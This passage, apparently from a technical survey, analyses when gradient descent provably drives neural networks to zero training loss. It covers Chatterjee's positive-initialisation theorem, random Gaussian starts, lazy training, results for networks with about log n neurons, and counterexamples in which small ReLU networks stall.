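At A = 1 the test fails for every radius r. Lowering all five output weights equally, by a total distance r, reduces the ratio to 11.4(1 − r/√5)². For r < √5, the product of this ratio and r² is at most 3.6, which is too small to pass the test. For r ≥ √5, the ball contains the point where the output weights are zero. This point is stationary and has loss 1, so the ratio there is zero. The threshold value of A for this example therefore lies between 1 and 10. Training from A = 1 may still succeed, because passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

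### Small experiments with A = 1

Chatterjee trained networks with two hidden layers and the smooth leaky ReLU on small synthetic data sets. All runs used full-batch gradient descent with step size 0.001 for 4,000 steps. He compared four ways to start:

1. The positive initialisation, with every entry of W_2 equal to 0.5 and every output weight equal to A = 1.
2. LeCun initialisation with Gaussian weights.
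3. The same Gaussian weights with each replaced by its absolute value.
4. Gaussian weights conditioned so that every entry of W_2 and W_3 lies in an interval [2M, 3M] with M > 0.

The loss curves are averaged over five random seeds. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the loss from the positive initialisation fell at a steady linear rate over several orders of magnitude. The LeCun runs did not consistently reach zero loss, while runs with conditioned Gaussian weights behaved much more like those with the positive initialisation. With ten neurons per layer, random initialisations did better but could still be noticeably slower. Chatterjee also varied A and found that small values slowed training substantially, but once A was large enough, the loss fell quickly and almost linearly on a logarithmic scale.

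These runs support the recipe more than the theorem. They use A = 1, which is far below the threshold of 143 from the general condition, and this value fails the test for data like the ten orthogonal inputs. The theorem therefore does not explain why the positive runs converged.

All runs share one step size, which also favours the positive start. With equal slopes, the first-layer part of |∇S|²/S is proportional to m_1(m_2 δA)² for the positive start. This factor is 31 for two layers of five neurons and 250 for two layers of ten, while the corresponding average for LeCun weights is 1 at any width. The loss therefore initially falls much more per step from the positive start. A larger step might have narrowed the gap, but the experiments did not test this.

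The sweep over A has the same problem. The speed of gradient flow and the curvature of the loss both grow in proportion to A², so the largest stable step shrinks in proportion to 1/A². For the ten orthogonal inputs, a step of 0.001 becomes unstable once A exceeds about 12, and at A = 143 the step would have to be below about 0.000007. Increasing A at a fixed step size therefore helps only until the step becomes unstable, and part of the speed-up is the same as a larger step would give.

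The average over seeds also doesn't show how many random starts failed. If four runs reached 10⁻⁸ and one stopped at 0.5, the mean would be 0.1. A plateau also need not mean a bad local minimum. By the forward argument of Nguyen and Hein, a stationary point of these networks with an invertible W_2 and non-zero output weights has zero loss. So runs that had not reached zero after 4,000 steps were either still moving slowly or near a point where W_2 or the output weights lose rank.

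Another feature of the positive start is that it makes all neurons in a layer identical. They begin with the same weights, receive the same gradients and remain identical throughout training. A network with five neurons per layer then computes

f(x) = 5a σ(5v σ(u·x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3,

with one shared value for each group of weights. While a and v stay positive, this is an increasing function of u·x, the projection of the input onto a single direction. Extra width changes the speed of training but not the kind of function the network can reach. That suffices to fit any labels when the inputs are linearly independent, as the single neuron did. The theorem also allows unequal positive entries, which break the symmetry.

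### Random Gaussian weights

Chatterjee's second theorem covers random initial weights, which most practitioners use. It keeps the same setting but requires all activation slopes to lie between two positive constants, which excludes tanh. The biases start at zero, and each layer's weights are Gaussian with variance proportional to one over the number of the layer's inputs. Gradient flow, and gradient descent with a small enough step, then reach zero loss, but the theorem guarantees this only with positive probability.

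The proof looks for random weights that happen to resemble a positive initialisation:

1. Suppose that every entry of W_2, …, W_L lies in [2M, 3M]. Within distance M of the start, all of these weights are at least M, so α is at least a constant times M^(2L−2).
2. The first layer is no longer zero, so the starting loss is at most a constant plus another constant times M^(2L−2)|W_1|², where |W_1| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
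3. The test with r = M compares this loss with a multiple of M^(2L). It passes if M is large and |W_1| is at most a small enough multiple of M. (Chatterjee's statement writes |W_1| ≤ M, but the estimates in the proof need a smaller multiple.)
4. |W_1| is unlikely to be much larger than its typical size, which does not grow with d. The main obstacle is that all the later weights must land in the interval.

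In a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, the layers after the first have 25 + 5 = 30 weights, each with variance 1/5. With M = 1 the interval is [2, 3], which begins 4.47 standard deviations above zero. One weight falls in this interval with probability 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, and all 30 do with probability (3.9 × 10⁻⁶)³⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶².

Even this probability is too high, because M = 1 is too small for the proof. With identity activations and λ_X equal to the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, the proof's estimates for L = 3 require M to exceed 12.7|W_1|. Since |W_1| is typically about √5 here, M must be at least 28, and the probability falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

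Chatterjee acknowledges that the bound is exponentially small in the number of later-layer weights. He adds that the probability is not low when the later layers are few and narrow, but this holds only for tiny networks. With one neuron in each hidden layer and M = 1, two weights must land in [2, 3], which happens about once in 2,200 draws. He also notes that repeated trials will eventually succeed, but a network with five neurons per layer would need more trials than anyone could make.

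The true chance of success may be far higher, since the event is sufficient but not necessary. With ten neurons per layer, the probability that all 110 later weights land in [2, 3] is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁹. The bound has little to do with ordinary training, since widening the network makes the bound far worse but improved the results from random starts in the experiments.

### Random batches with the same start

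Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks*, tried to extend the theorem to random batches. They replaced the discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation, which adds random noise to gradient flow. If the noise is small enough relative to the loss and its curvature in the ball, a condition like the local test guarantees convergence to zero loss with positive probability. Without noise, their condition reduces to Chatterjee's, under which gradient flow never fails, but their bound on the failure probability is 2√(f(w0)/α)/r instead of zero. They suspect this gap is an artefact of the proof.

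They could verify the noise conditions only for networks with identity activations. They initialized these networks in the same way, with a zero first layer, positive hidden weights and large output weights. For any failure probability δ' > 0, gradient descent converges with probability at least 1 − δ' if the output weights are large enough and the step parameter is small enough. They describe the non-linear case as an open problem.

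The data assumptions are nearly the opposite of Chatterjee's. The labels must be an exact linear function of the inputs, and the covariance matrix of the inputs must be positive definite. A finite data set has a positive definite covariance matrix only if it contains more than d examples, while Chatterjee's assumption of linearly independent inputs allows at most d. Although the two results share a starting point, no finite data set satisfies the assumptions of both.

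### Is it only linear regression?

The most serious objection is that a large A puts the network in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues roughly measure laziness by multiplying the distance between the initial outputs and the labels by the size of the model's second derivative, then dividing by the square of the first derivative's size. Training is lazy when the result is much smaller than 1. At a positive initialisation, the distance does not depend on A and both derivatives grow in proportion to A, so the measure shrinks like 1/A.

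Here the lazy limit is linear regression with an intercept, which is simpler than a kernel method on random features. All pre-activations are zero at the start, so each activation has the same slope on every input, and the factors from later layers do not depend on x. The gradient with respect to W_1 is therefore a constant times the input, the gradients with respect to the biases are constants, and all other gradients are zero. This makes the network's linearisation at the start a linear function of x plus a constant. As A grows, training approaches the linear regression, which can already fit any labels when the inputs are linearly independent.

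The example with two layers of five neurons shows how quickly this happens. The table lists the first-layer pre-activation at which the linearised network would output 1, and the actual network's output at that pre-activation, with the later weights at their starting values.

| Output weights A | Local test | Pre-activation | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| 10 | passes | 0.026 | 1.013 |
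| 286 | passes | 0.0009 | 1.0005 |

The activations hardly matter at A = 286, the threshold from the general condition. They matter somewhat at A = 1, the value used in the experiments, where the test fails for this data set.

Chatterjee accepts the connection to lazy training and describes the proof as directly in its spirit. He replies that the scaling and initialisation differ from the usual wide-network settings, so the theorem does not follow immediately from existing results. That is true, but the theorem is close to those results. Suppose one multiplies the output of a network with a positive initialisation by a fixed number s. The initial output is zero and the split inequality makes the tangent kernel positive definite, so the theorem of Chizat and colleagues gives convergence for large s. Chatterjee instead places the scale inside trainable output weights and gives an explicit initialisation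 and threshold. The lower bound on the kernel at fixed width is the more substantial contribution.

Changing only the output scale can switch a network of fixed width between feature learning and lazy training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, repeats the three-neuron copying experiment of Chizat and colleagues with 200 neurons, which turn towards the target directions at an output multiplier of 0.1 and barely move at 30. The survey notes that linearised networks tend to need more examples than real ones, but it also cites recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to linear, so a nearly linear regime is sometimes realistic.

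Apart from the overall scale, the imbalance between layers also affects feature learning. A positive initialisation makes the first layer learn fastest, because its gradient contains the factor A. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), unbalanced initialisations that speed up the early layers can accelerate feature learning in non-linear networks, while linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced ones. A positive initialisation with a moderate A might therefore lead to feature learning, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence at the scale where that would be likely.

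### The start, the data and new inputs

The special initialization is easy to set up, with one layer set to zero and the others to positive constants. The theorem therefore gives a usable training procedure, which a proof that good weights exist would not. But it does not explain why networks train well from the random weights that people use in practice, and the second theorem does little to explain this either.

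The restriction to d ≥ n, which Chatterjee acknowledges, is more fundamental. If n exceeds d, even by one, λ_X is zero and the required A is infinite. Adding neurons would not extend the proof to this case, because the proof uses only the part of the kernel that comes from the first-layer weights.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the trained network behaves on new inputs, as Chatterjee points out. The rows of W_1 start at zero and every update adds a combination of the training inputs to them, so any part of a new input that is orthogonal to all the training inputs has no effect on the prediction. If d = 4n and the inputs are random Gaussian vectors, this part makes up about three quarters of a new input's squared length. An input orthogonal to every training input gets the same prediction as the zero vector, whatever its true label.

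## Random starting weights: how many neurons are enough when d is at least n

Chatterjee's theorem for random Gaussian weights guarantees only a very small probability of success. For two-layer networks, however, gradient descent from a random start succeeds with probability close to one if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, or if they are linearly independent and the output weights are large and fixed. In both cases, on the order of log n neurons can be enough. These results also cover the ReLU, whose zero slope for negative inputs is the main obstacle in the proofs.

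### Every example needs an active neuron

Suppose every neuron of a two-layer ReLU network is off on example i. The network then predicts 0 on that example, all the downstream factors for it are zero, and the example contributes nothing to the gradient of S, however large its error. Row i of the tangent kernel H is also zero, so λ_min(H) = 0.

One active neuron per example is enough to avoid this when the inputs are linearly independent. For output weights c_r, the stronger form of the split inequality becomes

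λ_min(H) ≥ n λ_X · min_i (sum of c_r² over the neurons active on x_i).

So a proof has to show that each example keeps at least one active neuron whose output weight is not close to zero.

If the inputs are orthogonal and no neuron is active on x_i at the start, none ever becomes active on it. Under gradient flow, the pre-activation of neuron r on x_i changes at the rate (2c_r/n) z_i |x_i|² while the neuron is active on x_i and is constant otherwise. The prediction on x_i therefore stays at 0, and S cannot fall below y_i²/n.

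This gives a lower limit on the width. A neuron with Gaussian weights and no bias is active on a given input with probability ½, so all m neurons are off with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For orthogonal inputs the pre-activations on different examples are independent, and the chance that every example has an active neuron is

(1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n/2ᵐ).

If m is below a fixed fraction of log₂ n, this probability tends to zero as n grows, so the width must be at least of order log n. For n = 1,000 and seven neurons, the probability is about 0.04%.

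If the output weights cannot change sign, each example also needs an active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the example's label, because a neuron with a negative output weight cannot help to fit a positive label. A random neuron is active on a given example and has the right sign with probability ¼, so the chance that some example lacks such a neuron is at most n(¾)ᵐ. The table shows both probabilities for 1,000 orthogonal inputs, half of them with positive labels.

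| Neurons | Every example has an active neuron | Every example has an active neuron of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 38% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 19% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 88% |
| 47 | nearly 100% | above 99.8% |

The harder part is to show that these neurons stay active while training moves them.

### Large fixed output weights

Chen and colleagues solve this problem by making the output weights so large that the loss reaches zero before many neurons can switch off. Their network is again an average with fixed output weights, f(x) = (1/m) Σ c_r σ(w_r·x/√d), where each c_r is +ĉ or −ĉ at random and the first-layer weights start as standard normal numbers. The activation must be Lipschitz and have slope at least K > 0 on some interval I. The ReLU qualifies with any interval of positive numbers, and tanh with [−1, 1], where its slope is at least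 about 0.42.

Let R be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, and let η be the share of neurons whose pre-activation lies in I, taken for the example where this share is smallest. The proof keeps η away from zero:

1. By the split inequality, the loss falls at a relative rate of at least a constant times ĉ²η.
2. Neurons move only because the loss has a gradient, and the same gradient lowers the loss. On any example, the average speed of the pre-activations is at most a constant times the square root of the speed at which the loss falls.
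3. A neuron that starts in the middle third of I has to move by a third of the interval's length to leave it. By Markov's inequality, the share of neurons that have left is at most the average distance moved divided by that length.
4. Combining these bounds limits the total drop in η^(3/2), over the whole of training, to a constant times R|z(0)|/ĉ.
5. If ĉ is large enough, η therefore stays above a fixed fraction of its starting value, and the loss decays at a linear rate.

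The theorem guarantees success with probability 1 − δ if ĉ is at least a constant times R and m is at least a constant times (1 + ĉ²) log(n/δ). Chen and colleagues stress that the constants do not depend on n, but they do depend on |y|, the length of the vector of labels. In the proof, ĉ must exceed a constant times R|y|, and |y| grows like √n when the labels have ordinary size.

The factor 1 + ĉ² comes from the random start. Each starting output is of order ĉ/√m, and the proof requires the vector of all n outputs to have length at most |y|. Chen and colleagues bound the chance of a violation by summing the chances that each output exceeds |y|. But the vector can be longer than |y| even when every output is below |y|, so the bound has to use the threshold |y|/√n for each output. With this correction, the width becomes a multiple of R²n log(n/δ), far more than log n.

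The smaller width is enough again if the neurons start in pairs with equal first-layer weights and opposite output weights, because every initial output is then exactly zero. The width then only has to be large enough that each example has enough neurons in the middle third of I, and a width of order log(n/δ) ensures that.

The requirement on ĉ remains, and it depends on how well conditioned the inputs are. Part of the dependence on R comes from a loose estimate in step 2. Bounding the speed with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces R with the square root of the largest diagonal entry of XᵀX divided by its smallest eigenvalue. The table gives both factors for 1,000 random inputs.

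| Input dimension d | Factor R in the theorem | Factor with the tighter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,760 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 4,000 | 9 | 2 |

Even with the better factor, the argument requires ĉ above roughly 1,100 for a ReLU network with d = 4,000 and labels of ±1. This weakens the claim that the network learns features, because changing a prediction by 1 then requires the pre-activations to move by only 1/ĉ on average, or about 0.001, while their starting values are of order 1. If the actual movement is close to this minimum, training is nearly lazy.

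Their experiments show more movement in a related three-layer network in which they trained only the middle layer. With 600 training examples, that layer's pre-activations changed clearly under the 1/m scaling but hardly at all under the 1/√m scaling used in kernel proofs. The network with the 1/m scaling also had the lowest error on new data.

This network's fixed random first layer extends the theorem to d < n. The trained layer can be narrow, but the fixed layer's width must be of order n² log n because the argument, like that of Du and colleagues, controls each entry of an n × n matrix separately.

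### Training both layers on nearly orthogonal inputs

Dana and colleagues train both layers of a ReLU network and do not need large output weights. Their network is f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_r σ(w_r·x), with starting weights in random directions. Each neuron must start with an output weight at least as large as its weight vector, |a_r| ≥ |w_r|. Gradient flow keeps a_r² − |w_r|² constant, just as it kept a² − u² constant in the one-neuron network, so the inequality holds throughout training and a_r never changes sign. Dana and colleagues also show that training can fail without this condition.

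The condition is easy to satisfy by drawing w_r first and then choosing a larger a_r, but practitioners don't usually start this way. PyTorch's default initialization almost never satisfies the condition.

The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal. For inputs of length 1 and labels of equal absolute value, this means B < 1/√n, where B is the largest absolute eigenvalue of XᵀX with its diagonal set to zero. In general, the theorem's limit on B is 1/√n times the squared length of the shortest input times the ratio of the smallest to the largest label in absolute value. Labels ranging from 1 to 10 therefore make the limit ten times smaller than labels of equal absolute value do, and no label may be zero.

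Under these conditions, if m ≥ 4 log(n/ε), gradient flow drives the loss to zero with probability at least 1 − ε. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, 47 neurons are enough. The proof has three steps, given here for inputs of length 1 and labels of ±1.

1. *An active neuron gives progress.* Near-orthogonality keeps λ_X positive. By the split inequality the loss falls as long as every example has an active neuron with a non-zero output weight.

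2. *Some neuron stays active.* Take an example i with label 1, and follow the largest pre-activation on x_i among the neurons with positive output weights. Its rate of change is a positive multiple of z_i plus the interference from the other examples. The interference is at most B|z|, which is below 1 because B < 1/√n and |z| ≤ √n. If the prediction on x_i is zero or negative, then z_i ≥ 1, so the pre-activation rises. If the prediction is positive, some neuron with a positive output weight must already be active on x_i. The largest pre-activation can therefore never fall to zero. The argument for negative labels is the same with the signs reversed.

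3. *The start is good.* Every example has an active neuron of the right sign with probability at least 1 − n(¾)ᵐ. This is at least 1 − ε when m is at least log(n/ε)/log(4/3), or about 3.48 log(n/ε), which the theorem rounds up to 4 log(n/ε).

Without the rounding, 41 neurons would be enough in the example. Dana and colleagues also state that a good start needs a width of at least about 3 log(n/ε). That constant does not follow from their proof, because one inequality goes in the wrong direction, but a width of order log n is necessary regardless.

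Step 2 uses the bound |z| ≤ √n throughout training, which implicitly requires the bound to hold at the start. The starting loss must therefore not exceed that of a network that predicts zero. Dana and colleagues state the result for any scale of the starting weights, but when the inputs are not exactly orthogonal, their argument needs the starting predictions to be small compared with the labels. High dimension helps keep these predictions small, because a random weight vector of fixed length has a pre-activation of only about 1/√d on an input of length 1.

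A network with only 47 neurons can still have many parameters. Random inputs need d ≥ Cn², with C about 4, to be nearly orthogonal, so for 1,000 examples d is about 4 million and the first layer has about 190 million weights. The direct construction of Zhang and colleagues fits the same data with 2n + d parameters, or about 4 million.

The proof does not always need linearly independent inputs. Dana and colleagues extend it to 2d inputs in d dimensions, made up of d orthogonal vectors and their negatives. These inputs are linearly dependent, so λ_X is zero, but no ReLU neuron without a bias is active on both x and −x, so the two examples never interfere with each other. The extension requires exact opposites, because if one input is slightly off, a neuron can be active on both and the proof fails. Dana and colleagues consider this a weakness of their method and expect the result itself to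 hold under small perturbations.

### The speed of convergence

Dana and colleagues speed up the flow by a factor of m and take S/2 as the loss, which makes the guaranteed rate of order 1/n. When the network has nearly fitted the data, the average of a_r σ(w_r·x_i) over the neurons is close to ±1 for every example. Since |a_r| ≥ |w_r|, the sum of a_r² over the neurons active on x_i, divided by m, is then at least about 1. The split inequality then implies that the loss decays at a rate of at least about 2/n.

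For exactly orthogonal inputs they also prove an upper limit on the rate, of order 1/√n for a fixed number of neurons. To see where this range comes from, suppose one neuron alone fits k orthonormal inputs with label 1, and |a| is close to |w|. The neuron's pre-activation on each input is |w|/√k, so an exact fit requires |a||w| = m√k and hence a² ≈ m√k. The loss on these examples then falls at a rate between 2√k/n and 4√k/n, which is of order 1/n when k = 1 and of order 1/√n when k is proportional to n. The rate increases with k because a neuron that fits more examples has to grow larger, which makes the gradient larger. For n = 1,000, the rate is at least 0.002 with one example per neuron and at least 0.045 with 500.

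Dana and colleagues prove that suitable starting weights can produce a rate of any order between the two extremes. After a random start with about log n neurons, each neuron is active on about half of the examples, which suggests the faster rate. They conjecture that the rate is of order 1/√n with high probability. When they trained 500 networks on between 1,000 and 2,000 orthogonal inputs in 2,000 dimensions, the measured rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the conjecture.

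Training starts more slowly than that, at a rate of order 1/n while the neurons still have their starting size. A neuron aligned with its k examples then grows exponentially until its squared length reaches about m√k. If each of m neurons has its own group of n/m examples, this growth takes about ¼√(nm) log(nm) units of time, or 85 units for n = 1,000 and two neurons. The loss hardly changes for most of this time, then drops. Dana and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of groups the loss curve approaches a staircase as n grows, with at most one step per group. Each step takes up a share of the training time that shrinks only like 1/log n, so the steps are sharp only for enormous n.

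### Small starting weights

The staircase becomes sharp at finite n if the starting weights are very small. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) describe this case in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs*. Their inputs are orthonormal, both layers train, and the output is a plain sum over the neurons. The starting weights are proportional to a small number λ and satisfy |a_r| = |w_r|.

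At this scale the direction of a neuron changes much faster than its length. The network's output is close to zero, so the residuals equal the labels, and neuron r turns towards or away from the vector

(1/n) × the sum of y_i x_i over the examples on which it is active.

How fast a neuron turns does not depend on its length. The length grows exponentially, but it starts so small that it stays negligible until the direction has settled. Researchers call this early alignment. Neurons that are active on the same examples and have the same output sign end up pointing the same way.

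Let D₊ be the sum of y_i x_i/n over the examples with positive labels, and D₋ the same sum for negative labels. Suppose that D₊ is the longer of the two. Training then passes through four phases:

1. The neurons align while all of them remain tiny.
2. The neurons aligned with D₊ grow and fit all positive labels, after a time of about log(1/λ)/|D₊|. The weights are then close to a saddle point, where the negative labels still have their full error.
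3. The neurons aligned with −D₋ grow and fit the negative labels, after a time of about log(1/λ)/|D₋|.
4. The loss converges to zero at an exponential rate.

For 600 labels of 1 and 400 of −1, the lengths are 0.0245 and 0.02. According to the formulas, when λ = 10⁻⁶, S drops at about 560 and 690 units of time. It stays near 1 until the first drop and near 0.4 until the second, then goes to zero. In an experiment with two examples and 60 neurons, gradient descent left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000.

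No PL inequality with a useful constant holds along this whole path, because the ratio |∇S|²/S is almost zero near the saddles. Boursier and colleagues therefore analyse the first three phases directly and use a local PL inequality only for the last one. For that phase, they adapt Chatterjee's argument that the path cannot leave a ball if this ratio is large enough throughout it. His theorem does not cover the ReLU, but they call the adaptation straightforward and leave out the proof.

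The analysis also identifies which solution training finds. As λ tends to zero, the limit is an exact fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Half of this sum is

√(sum of y_i² over positive labels) + √(sum of y_i² over negative labels),

which is 44.5 for the 600 and 400 labels. A network that used a separate neuron for every example would have a value of 1,000. The minimum-norm solution computes the same function as a network with two neurons, one for each sign.

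The theorem has two demanding conditions. The starting scale λ must be exponentially small in n, so 10⁻⁶ is far too large for 1,000 examples, and the times above only illustrate the formulas. The network must also have a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on every positive example, and one with a negative output weight that is active on every negative example. With ten examples of each sign, a random neuron is of the first kind with probability 2⁻¹¹, and about 11,000 neurons are needed to have both kinds with 99% probability. For large n, the required width is exponential in n.

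Boursier and colleagues expected that fewer neurons would still fit the data, but with more saddles during training and a larger final norm. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved this for widths from about log(n)/log(4/3), or 24 neurons for n = 1,000, up to an exponential limit. In the limit of small starting weights, training jumps from saddle to saddle. At each jump, one neuron grows from zero and fits all remaining examples of its sign that activate it. The next neuron to jump is the first to grow to a noticeable size, and a short algorithm computes the order and times of the jumps without training the network. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 orthonormal inputs, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

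The smaller width increases the sum of squared weights only modestly. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign. If n₊ labels equal 1, the neurons for them contribute about √(n₊/2) + √(n₊/4) + √(n₊/8) + … ≈ 2.4√n₊ to half the sum of squared weights, compared with √n₊ for a single shared neuron. For the 600 and 400 labels, the estimate is 107, compared with 44.5 for one shared neuron per sign. Town and colleagues prove an upper bound of five times (√n₊ + √n₋) times the largest label, where n₋ is the number of negative labels, with probability approaching one as n₊ and n₋ grow.

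*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025) studies training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. For orthogonal inputs, guaranteeing that training reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss requires a network size of order min(2ⁿ, nᵈ), which is 2ⁿ because orthogonal inputs have d ≥ n. Without the penalty, reaching zero training loss requires only about log n neurons.

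### The gap between n and n² dimensions

The condition d ≥ Cn² in the theorem of Dana and colleagues comes from the interference bound in step 2. For random inputs of length 1, the inner product of two different inputs is about 1/√d in size. If the errors on the other examples had signs unrelated to these inner products, their combined push on example i would be about √(n/d), which is small when d is a large enough multiple of n. The proof allows for the worst case, in which all the errors push example i the same way. The interference can then reach B|z|, which is about 2√(n/d) × √n = 2n/√d, and this is below 1 only if d exceeds 4n². A better proof would have to show that training does not produce errors close to the worst case, which is difficult because the errors depend on the inputs as soon as training begins.

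The theorem of Chen and colleagues avoids this loss and holds when d is any fixed multiple of n above one, such as 4n. But it applies only when the output weights are fixed during training and scale like √n. For trained output weights of ordinary size, Dana and colleagues most want to extend their result to d ≥ Cn, and they expect the proof to need new techniques. Their experiments suggest that such a result holds, since their networks reached zero loss even with many more examples than dimensions.

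No one seems to have proved yet that a ReLU network with about log n neurons and ordinary output weights reaches zero loss when both layers train on random inputs with d between about n and n². In May 2026, Town and colleagues assumed exactly orthogonal inputs and listed nearly orthogonal ones as future work.

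## Where small networks fail, and what other guarantees assume

The proofs for networks with about log n neurons need nearly orthogonal inputs because they must show that each example keeps a suitable active neuron. When inputs are correlated, training on the other examples can switch that neuron off, even if the inputs are linearly independent.

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network with tiny starting weights has to fit two inputs of length 1, x_1 and x_2, with inner product 0.9 and labels 1 and −½. Each output weight starts larger in absolute value than the length of its neuron's weight vector, so it keeps its sign, and only neurons with negative output weights can fit the label −½. Suppose also that such a neuron starts with pre-activations of 1 on x_1 and 0.6 on x_2, in units of the tiny starting scale.

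1. While the network's output is close to zero, the residuals equal the labels. In suitable units of time, the pre-activation on x_2 changes at the rate −(0.9 × 1 − ½) = −0.4, and the one on x_1 at the rate −(1 − 0.9 × ½) = −0.55.
2. After 1.5 units, the pre-activation on x_2 reaches zero, while the one on x_1 is still 0.175.
3. From then on only example 1 acts on the neuron. It lowers both pre-activations until the neuron is off on both examples and stops moving.

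A neuron whose pre-activation starts at 1 on both examples reaches zero on x_1 first, when its pre-activation on x_2 is still about 0.27. After that, example 2 pushes the pre-activation on x_1 up whenever it is negative, and example 1 pushes it back down as soon as it is positive. The pre-activation on x_1 therefore stays at zero, while the one on x_2 grows at a rate of only about 0.1. A wide network almost certainly contains neurons of this kind, but a narrow one may not. Without them, the network's prediction on x_2 never becomes negative and S stays at or above 1/8, even though λ_X = 0.05 is positive.

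### Neurons that all turn the same way

With more examples than dimensions, training can fail at any width. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, extended the analysis of early alignment from orthogonal inputs to general data. Their starting weights are proportional to λ/√m, and each output weight is at least as large as its neuron's weight vector. If λ is small enough, most neurons turn towards one of a few directions, or switch off on every example, before any of them grows noticeably. These directions are the critical points, on the unit sphere, of the function

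G(w) = (1/n) × the sum of y_i (w · x_i) over the examples on which w is active.

The theorem assumes that G has no saddle points. The threshold for λ depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also holds in the infinite-width limit.

Orthogonal inputs have on the order of 2ⁿ such directions, and alignment does no harm there. Correlated inputs may have only one. Boursier and Flammarion show what follows with three examples in two dimensions. One data set of their type has the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9, each with a second coordinate of 1 that serves as a bias, and the labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Training goes through three phases:

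1. Every neuron that has a positive output weight and is active on some example turns towards the sum of y_i x_i/n, which is (0, 0.7). A neuron pointing this way is active on all three examples.
2. These neurons grow together and act as a single linear function, which approaches the least-squares fit. Here that fit is the constant 0.7.
3. The residuals settle at 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and the loss levels off at 0.18.

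Two neurons are enough to fit these data exactly, for example with σ(0.1 − x) + σ(x/0.9). Gradient flow does not find this solution even with infinitely many neurons.

Training stops because 0.3x_1 − 0.6x_2 + 0.3x_3 = 0, so the gradient vanishes for every neuron active on all three examples. If the inputs were linearly independent, non-zero residuals could not cancel like this. A neuron with a positive output weight that was active only on the first or the last example would still lower the loss, but no such neuron remains after the alignment. Adding a neuron with a negative output weight never lowers the loss, whichever examples it is active on.

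This can happen despite the mean-field theorems, which guarantee a global minimum if the neurons start in all directions and their distribution converges. Those proofs need the neurons to keep covering all directions during training. Boursier and Flammarion point out that the coverage persists for differentiable activations, and for the ReLU with infinitely many examples. With the ReLU and a finite data set, the neurons can permanently stop covering some directions.

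The counterexample depends on the initial weights. If the output weights start smaller than the weight vectors, some of them change sign and the network fits the three points. A very wide leaky ReLU network also fits them. But neither change works in general. On a larger data set, a network with smaller initial output weights still ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, and fitting the data required eight. Starting with much larger weights prevents the alignment but moves the network towards lazy training.

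### More examples, fewer directions

Adding examples can make the problem worse. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied the case where d stays fixed and n grows, with labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. As n grows, the function G approaches its average over the input distribution, which has only two critical directions for these labels. One direction fits the examples on the positive side of the linear function, and the other fits those on the negative side.

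Once n exceeds a constant times d³ log d, the network provably converges to a sum of two ReLU pieces. Each piece is the least-squares fit to the examples on its side, so the result is nearly linear and cannot fit the noise. The theorem holds for every width m, with a failure probability of order d²/n + 2⁻ᵐ. It requires tiny starting weights, a symmetric input distribution and, most restrictively, that no input is almost perpendicular to the true weight vector.

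The experiments dropped the last condition and used Gaussian inputs with d = 5 and a network of 10,000 neurons, or 60,000 parameters. Stochastic gradient descent fitted the training data exactly up to about n = 3,000 but not beyond, although the network had 20 times as many parameters as examples at that point. With 500 examples, 69% of the neurons pointed clearly away from the least-squares direction (a cosine below 0.9 in absolute value), but with 5,000 examples only 9% did. The threshold in n was measured at only one value of d, so it does not test the power d³ in the theorem.

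This training failure improves the predictions. Past the threshold, the network's error on new data was close to the noise level, while the networks that fitted every noisy label did much worse. The convergence theorems therefore guarantee an outcome, zero training loss, that is not always better.

As n grows, the training loss approaches the population loss. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* covers the bad minima of the population loss when one ReLU network learns to copy another. At a bad minimum, some of the copy's neurons point in the opposite direction to the target neurons they should match, and the rest turn to offset the error. The two effects cancel in the gradient, so the reversed neurons cannot turn back. Each number of reversed neurons has its own loss level, which explains why the runs ended at a few distinct values. Extra neurons make the minima with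 few reversed neurons unstable, but some minima with more reversed neurons can persist. The equations do not contain d, so a higher input dimension does not remove these minima when examples are unlimited.

### Output weights that start too small

Dana and colleagues' condition |a_r| ≥ |w_r| matters even when the inputs are orthogonal. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 2 and −1, and the network has two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations all start at 1. The output weights start at 0.01 and −0.01, so each label has an active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the label.

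1. Each output weight changes at a rate proportional to the sum of the residuals times the neuron's pre-activations, which is about 2 − 1 = 1 for both neurons. The negative output weight therefore turns positive almost at once.
2. With positive output weights, both neurons' pre-activations on x_2 fall, because the label there is negative. Both reach zero.
3. Since the inputs are orthogonal, neither neuron becomes active on x_2 again. The prediction there stays at 0 and S ends at ½.

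If the output weights had started above √2, the length of the weight vectors, they would have kept their signs and training would have reached zero loss. Dana and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs for a family of two-example data sets whose labels have opposite signs, provided the larger label is big enough and the ratio of the two lies in a certain range.

### How many examples a small network can fit

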